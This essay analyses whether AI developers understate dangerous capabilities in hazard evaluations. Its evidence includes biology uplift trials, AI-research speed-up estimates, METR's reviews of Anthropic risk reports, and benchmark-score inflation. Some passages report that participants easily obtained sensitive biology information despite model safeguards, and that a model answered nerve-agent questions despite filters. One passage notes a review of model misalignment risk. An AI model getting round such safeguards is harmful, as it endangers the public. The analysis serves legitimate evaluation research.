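Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company hadn't established was far enough below one. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's caution was largely justified.

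OpenAI did much the same in July when it rated ChatGPT agent High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought releasing the agent without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August. Stein-Perlman recorded that, by the end of that month, Google DeepMind had said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might be dangerous in biology, and xAI had said the same of Grok 4.

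These ratings weaken the case for concealment but strengthen the complaint that scores don't determine verdicts. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that the agent performed much like o3, which OpenAI had rated below High three months earlier. OpenAI explained that small improvements can together push a model over a threshold, even if no single one looks important. This is reasonable, but it means staff decided when the total was large enough, and in this case they used that discretion to be more careful.

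Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time. It didn't explain how it had concluded that the weaker model was below the threshold.

Once a company has installed safeguards, it loses most of its reason to want a low score, as the incentive argument predicts. But weak safeguards take little effort, so a company can also admit that its model may be dangerous without taking on much of a burden. Stein-Perlman found Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence about their biological safeguards fairly good. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked. xAI claimed to have filters against chemical weapons, but Grok still answered direct questions about making a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman allowed that xAI might have made its filters narrow on purpose.

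### A trial in a real laboratory

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, ran the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no procedures, and had to work out which materials to use.

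The trial's three core tasks, out of five, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The trial gave no evidence that AI raised the completion rate (P = 0.759).

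But with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

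Other measures suggest that AI helped a little:

- In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished about six days earlier.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

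Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for the models and users in the trial.

The result surprised people who had expected benchmark scores to carry over to the laboratory. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although only 17 took part. After learning the results, 65 people answered a second survey, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

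Developers benefit from a reassuring result like this one, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body backed by the large AI companies, helped pay for the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, another funder, each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the registration and blind judging would have made the outcome difficult to bias.

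### Help at the computer

The second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a much larger effect. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems.

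Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A critical post called *Novice Uplift?* gives the underlying accuracy as 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the assisted novices got most questions wrong. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) Scores were low partly because some tests, including the virology one, gave credit only to people who identified every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get the whole question right only 24% of the time.

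The sample is a bigger weakness. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific training did the coding problems, usually one each. Participants knew when they had AI, and a few found some of the public benchmark questions online. The effect is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

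The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Some participants must have rejected good answers or asked poor questions. This under-elicitation by users also affected the laboratory trial, where 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, warned in his METR post that such studies may understate what models can do for people who have had more time to learn to use them. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

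### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

The two studies are compatible because a person can learn the right answer from a model and still fail to carry it out. Hong and colleagues add that many benchmarks use technical questions written by experts. A beginner may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from text.

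A benchmark can therefore exaggerate practical danger even when the developer has tested weakly. Suppose that a developer reports that its model gives good advice 50% of the time, while better elicitation would raise this to 90%. Suppose also that a beginner with good advice has a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work, and that one with bad advice always fails. The beginner's chance of success is then

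$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%$$

rather than the 5% that the developer's figure implies. The developer has understated the model's ability by 40 percentage points, yet someone who read its score of 50% as the chance of making a pathogen would still overstate the danger more than fivefold. These numbers are invented, and the real ones depend heavily on whether beginners fail because of their hands or because of their instructions.

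*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that bad instructions mattered more than the trial had suggested. It examined the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list. That step happens entirely on a computer, so AI should be good at it. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them made the right product, which suggested that about four in five had failed in the lab work.

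But many people requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original figures. The people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway, so 41% may be too high. Still, the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

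This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because software updates can fix bad advice much faster than people can learn manual skills. Forecasters who had seen the original results expected only 7% of an AI group to finish the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026. The reanalysis is a reason to think 7% is too low.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the need for manual skill is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory techniques. Their opinion carries some weight, since they and their SecureBio colleagues have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. But the trial is better evidence about beginners, and in it most beginners failed tasks that experts had expected many of them to complete.

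Newer models still struggle with some realistic written work. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had changed a published procedure to suit a real experiment, and asked nine models to make the changes. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the marks and the others between 34.1% and 47.1%. The researchers work for Benchling, which makes laboratory software, and the tasks cover ordinary biology. Even the best of ten attempts fell well short of full marks, so a lack of attempts can't fully explain the low scores.

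People with laboratory training may gain more from AI than beginners do. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plan was not fully workable.

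## AI research: what outside testers found

In AI research, the dangerous ability and the profitable one are nearly the same. A company can sell a model that helps with ordinary biology and block questions about pathogens. It can't block dangerous AI research requests in the same way, because the danger comes from how fast the work goes overall, not from any single request.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research squeezes many years of progress into months. That would leave people much less time to check for new dangers.

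Faster AI research is also what developers most want, and they can benefit from it without proving it to anyone. A company that wants to sell a hacking model has to show customers that the model can hack. But the first users of a model that does AI research are the developer's own engineers, who will finish the next model sooner whether or not the company publishes a high score. A developer could therefore use the ability fully and still prefer to report a low score in its risk documents. However, investors and recruits like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, which gives the developer a reason to report a high score.

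### The RE-Bench comparison

The closest thing to a direct retest came in early 2025 and used RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. For its Claude Sonnet 3.7 system card, Anthropic ran a modified version of four of them, including speeding up a program on a graphics chip and repairing a damaged language model. The tasks take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

Each task comes with a working but mediocre solution. A model that does no better than this solution scores 0, and one that matches an expert's solution scores 1:

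$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{model's result} - \text{starting result}}{\text{expert's result} - \text{starting result}}$$

If the starting program handles 100 items a second and the expert's handles 300, a model that reaches 150 scores 0.25. A model that beats the expert scores above 1, so these figures aren't success rates and can't be converted to log-odds.

| Tester | Model | Average score on the four tasks |
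|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.51 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.24 |

(Sonnet 3.6 is a nickname for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

The retest gap for Sonnet 3.6 is 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. METR published its score first, so the usual explanation, that outsiders test later with better tools, doesn't apply.

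Anthropic warned in the card that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, which it said it hoped to reduce. The scores could differ because speed tests depend on the machine and because Anthropic had altered the tasks. Anthropic and METR may also have set different time limits, allowed different numbers of attempts or treated failed runs differently. Anthropic left failed runs out of its chart of the results but didn't explain whether it also left them out of its average.

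The warning was honest, but readers still could not tell how much of the gap came from weak elicitation. Anthropic could have settled this by running one model in METR's setup.

In the rest of the card, Anthropic describes less generous testing for AI research than for biology or hacking. It used best-of-N sampling in its biology tests and allowed up to 30 attempts at hacking challenges. For AI research, it listed tools, refined prompts, self-reflection and external memory, but not best-of-N. It had once planned to allow ten attempts at such tasks but allowed only one. A single attempt is a defensible choice, though, if the question is whether a model can do a job reliably.

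Better elicitation would probably not have changed the verdict on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's main evidence was that the model solved 23% of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, against a threshold of 50%. According to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of technical notes on the models, Anthropic's advertised score on nearly the whole benchmark rose from 63.7% to 70.3% when the company ran several attempts in parallel and ranked them. A similar gain on the hard tasks would have left the model far below the threshold.

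Sonnet 3.7 came much closer on the duplicate-removal task, which Opus 4 later passed. It met the required standard in 4 of 30 trials, two short of the 20% threshold.

### Google DeepMind's rescoring

Google DeepMind changed one of its own scores by an even larger amount. It first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, using single attempts. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

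An increase of this size needs nothing unusual. With a 15% chance on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight is

$$1 - 0.85^8 \approx 73\%$$

The higher figure is probably the better guide to danger. Engineering tasks of this kind usually have a measurable result, such as how fast a program runs, so a laboratory can try many versions and keep the best one.

In its model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google also used single attempts for general benchmarks unless it noted otherwise, so the original figure doesn't show that it treated a hazard evaluation worse than its advertised tests. It seems to have applied its usual rule to a test that the rule didn't suit, and then corrected the result, which made its model look more dangerous.

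The tests used in both episodes are becoming too easy to show that a newer model lacks the ability they measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page converts METR's published run logs into passes and failures. On that simpler measure, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.62 and its successor, Opus 4.6, scores 0.97.

### A survey in place of a test

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of independent work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

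The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero.

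Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It didn't follow up in the same way with those who had given the reassuring answer, so the process could only lower the number of worried employees. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

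One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026), summarizing its original review, describes this as a significant problem with how the evidence was presented. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and wrote a second version of the review without that objection.

The wording of the survey may have influenced the answers too. Respondents read in the introduction that their answers would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because of its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity.

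METR's other main objection was that the threshold required full automation of research. Progress could become dangerously fast before then, if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the research directions.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A developer has no evidence from public use when it decides whether to release a model.

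The survey is a clearer example of a biased test than the RE-Bench scores, because METR could identify the choices that lowered the result. Those choices don't prove a motive. Anthropic gave METR the questions and the details of the follow-up, and although Anthropic could have vetoed the review, it removed nothing.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considers a different danger, that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own. The review, written for METR in October, covered Anthropic's August report. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Such a review can find gaps in a developer's reasoning, but it can't show whether the developer's tests brought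 out everything a model could do.

### Just under a factor of two

By the summer of 2026, the question had moved from what a model could do alone to how much AI was speeding up the whole company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the relevant threshold in Anthropic's policy. A model crosses it if overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

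In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

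In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Weak elicitation can't explain this disagreement, since METR and Anthropic were looking at the same figures. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the most important doubt, whether the company had already crossed its own threshold. According to the incentive argument, trouble is most likely in close cases like this one. However, Anthropic showed the private version to an outsider that was free to publish its conclusions.

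METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, came out on the same day as the review. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about 15 interviews. They didn't test the unreleased models themselves, so the study isn't strictly an independent re-evaluation.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the composite gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

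The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. If the first is right, past under-elicitation is making Anthropic's progress look faster than it is.

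Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on how one reads the rule. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the total is 2, AI alone accounts for

$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$$

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concludes that Anthropic has probably met the policy's threshold. She reads the policy as requiring only that the total pace has doubled and that AI is the plausible reason. A stricter reader could say that AI itself hasn't doubled the pace, but Cotra's reading seems closer to the rule as she summarises it. However, METR's baseline was an average that included a slow stretch, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Using that rate could bring the total speed-up below twofold.

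Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. That reason is believable, but it would apply equally to evidence that embarrassed the company.

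### Risk documents and public statements

Anthropic described the acceleration in several places within about three months. The late September figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Cotra and Brinsa report the others.

| Date in 2026 | Where | What Anthropic or its chief executive said |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Research is significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
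| September | Public argument by Dario Amodei, the chief executive | AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the industry should slow down |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The speed-up is at least 1.5 times |
| Early November | Filing for the sale of shares | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |

The risk documents are more restrained than the other two, as we would expect if developers had an incentive to understate dangerous capabilities. But the statements don't contradict each other, since "at least 1.5" is compatible with 2 and the pace may have risen between August and November. Amodei also called for a slowdown when he gave his warning, which makes it less likely that he meant it as advertising.

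Both audiences for the share filing favour a high estimate. Investors like to hear that research is accelerating, and lawyers want the company to disclose any serious risk so that it isn't sued for leaving it out. In the Risk Report, by contrast, a high estimate would have brought Anthropic extra duties under its own policy.

A company can also choose between very different speedup figures without lying. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra shows how it could be consistent with an overall twofold speedup.

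Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace, and computing power is still growing at its old rate. For the total to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast:

$$0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$$

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same experimental computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. The assumptions are rough, but "12 times faster" from a developer's staff and "less than twice" from its risk report may describe the same laboratory.

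### Why the ability is getting harder to measure

Some parts of research are still difficult to score in METR's newest tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than the original ones. Timing three skilled people on a 20-hour task would use 60 hours of expert labour, so even tests with clear answers are becoming expensive to build.

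Other parts of research have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America describes two of METR's attempts to test models on this kind of work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results suggest that models still lack some of the judgement that research needs, but they are harder to trust as evidence of a limit than a failure to speed up a program. A tester working on program speed can change the prompt, try again and see at once whether the result improved. But someone has to read each new evaluation a model designs, so testers will try fewer prompts and are more likely to miss one that works.

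## General benchmarks: do advertised scores survive a retest?

A reader also needs retests of general benchmarks to judge whether developers put less effort into testing dangerous abilities than impressive ones. A developer can sometimes get a high score without improving the model it sells, which complicates the comparison.

### Ways to raise a score

One method is to enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their contests:

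$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private versions of their own on the site and found that a company could gain rank this way even with identical versions.

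Identical models can get different ratings because each rating is based on a limited number of votes. If ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten identical models will on average be rated about 15 points too high. A gain of 100 points would need much more noise than that, so much of it probably comes from real differences between versions. Choosing the better version is ordinary product development, provided the company then releases it.

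In April 2025 Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. Meta disclosed that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". The version people could download was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena ranked it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before the launch.

A developer can also raise a score by spending more on computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark of visual puzzles, reported two scores for an early version of o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which nearly halved its errors.

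Training on questions similar to the test's is harder to detect. It can raise a score without making the model much better at anything else, even if the developer has never seen the actual questions. ARC Prize tries to limit this by withholding some puzzles and, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), reports record scores only on those.

Some inflated scores are accidents. The Decoder reported that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each project's full history, including later changes, so the model could look up the fixes instead of working them out.

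A reader can distinguish inflation from a mere difference in settings by checking whether a customer could reproduce the advertised score with the model on sale and the disclosed settings. Meta's rating fails this test, even though Meta labelled the version it used. ARC Prize disclosed the computation behind its two figures for o3, but the o3 that OpenAI later sold was also a different version from the one tested.

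### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve over 25% of them, while every other available model solved less than 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the released model solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

In log-odds, the retest gap is

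$$L(0.10) - L(0.25) = -2.20 - (-1.10) = -1.10$$

so the odds of a correct answer were a third of what OpenAI had announced.

Much of the difference has an innocent explanation. Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and BusinessGhana, reprinting a TechCrunch article, reported that this version used more computing power than the one OpenAI launched. Epoch AI also used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but most people remembered the 25%, which came from a model customers could not buy.

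Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them and can see the solutions, except for a holdout set. This access would have made it easier for OpenAI to train its models on the test problems or similar ones, though no public evidence shows that it did. Epoch AI can publish its own tests of any model and use the holdout set to check for such training.

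This episode affects how to read the asymmetry, which is the retest gap on hazard evaluations minus the gap on general benchmarks. If an outsider had repeated one of o3's hazard evaluations and got exactly OpenAI's score, the asymmetry would have been 0 − (−1.10), or +1.10, without any weak hazard testing. A positive asymmetry can therefore mean that a developer overstated its model's mathematical ability, so a reader needs to look at both gaps before concluding that the developer tested dangerous capabilities weakly.

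### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. Because the score isn't a success rate, gaps on this benchmark are in percentage points rather than log-odds.

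In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps from the public. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part of that record.

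OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarises old history instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is doubtful because the Opus figure seems to come from the private games, and Sol had done worse on those than on the public ones. The article also quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and the cost. He ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark.

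ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one from a standard setup that gives every model the same minimal interface and one from a "provider adapter" that uses the memory features a developer built for its own model.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other two come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with about 80%, so which company's model ranks first depends on the setup.

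OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9% score, which was measured by an outside group, ARC Prize. The score didn't depend on higher spending, since the best adapter run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run cost $26,000. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, while its standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

The 37-point gap therefore seems to come from a difference in settings, and the higher score better shows what a customer can get from the model. The standard score is better for comparing companies because the test excludes each maker's own memory features, even for models that depend on them.

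The same reasoning applies to hazard evaluations, where an attacker will use whatever features help. An outside evaluator who gives every model the same plain scaffold may rank them fairly but still miss much of what the strongest model can do.

OpenAI's response to Sol's score is also evidence about effort. Puzzled by a disappointing result on a public benchmark, the company read through the model's attempts, found the cause and published a correction. It reported no such investigation when GPT-5 scored lower than a smaller version of itself on simulated network attacks. That contrast fits the incentive argument. But in one case OpenAI used better elicitation on a hazard evaluation first. It let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarise its history in hacking tests in November 2025, eight months before it asked for the same feature on ARC-AGI-3.

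### When outsiders do better

A developer that wants a high score may still not find the best method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens on screen, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% for OpenAI's own improved setup.

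That is a positive retest gap of 57 points on a test that OpenAI had a strong incentive to do well on. If the same gap had appeared on a hacking test, many people would have taken it as proof that OpenAI hadn't tried. But OpenAI limited itself to general settings, while Zeng and colleagues designed their scaffold for this benchmark. They also used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

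Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. It used its existing product, so a large gain doesn't always require a scaffold written for the benchmark.

Outside testers sometimes start with a weaker setup than the developers' and later improve it. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many models' scores on the software-repair benchmark rose when Epoch AI upgraded its testing methods, though the models hadn't changed. A reader who had compared Epoch AI's older scores with the developers' might have accused the developers of exaggerating, when part of the gap came from Epoch AI's older methods.

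### The typical gap

The best systematic comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. From the frontier models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI chose the best one it had tested from each developer and compared the developer's published score with the score from its own runs. Most scores matched closely, and systematic overestimates were rare.

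When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, on GPQA under different prompts and settings, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much. The typical gap between a developer's GPQA score and an outsider's is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, and developers' scores are not clearly higher or lower overall.

GPQA is easy to reproduce, however. The model reads a question and picks an answer, so the tester makes few choices that could change the result. Close agreement on GPQA is therefore weak evidence that scores on long coding tasks or games would also agree.

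One exception involves a model that also has a hazard retest. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI got 55% on average over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points, and attributed the difference to settings. The retest gap is

$$L(0.55) - L(0.65) = 0.20 - 0.62 = -0.42$$

This is Sonnet 3.6, the model that METR scored much higher than Anthropic did on AI research tasks. Outside testers got a lower score than Anthropic on the advertised benchmark and a higher one on the hazard evaluation, as we would expect if developers' incentives affected their results.

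This case is the closest thing to a complete measurement of the asymmetry for a single model, but it is shaky. The two gaps are on different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other, and a written quiz has little in common with hours of programming. A 10-point gap is also unusual for GPQA. Someone who searches many models for a striking pair will eventually find one, so this case can't count for much without others like it.

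### Chinese models and the choice of benchmarks

A developer can publish accurate scores and still make its model look better than it is by choosing which tests to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an example in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights.

CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. On CAISI's wider set, V4 was closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old. The table gives CAISI's results for V4 and Opus 4.6 on six of its nine benchmarks.

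| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |

V4 keeps up on the first three, which are all public. It falls well behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which few outsiders have seen. Based on all nine benchmarks, CAISI estimates that Opus 4.6 has about three times V4's odds of solving a given task.

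This pattern could come from training close to public tests. But V4 also did badly on the hacking benchmark, whose challenges come from a public website, so test secrecy can't explain all of its low scores. V4 may be weaker at long tasks with tools, or CAISI's scaffold may have suited it less well. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only part of the benchmark. As an American agency comparing Chinese and American models, CAISI isn't a disinterested judge, though it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

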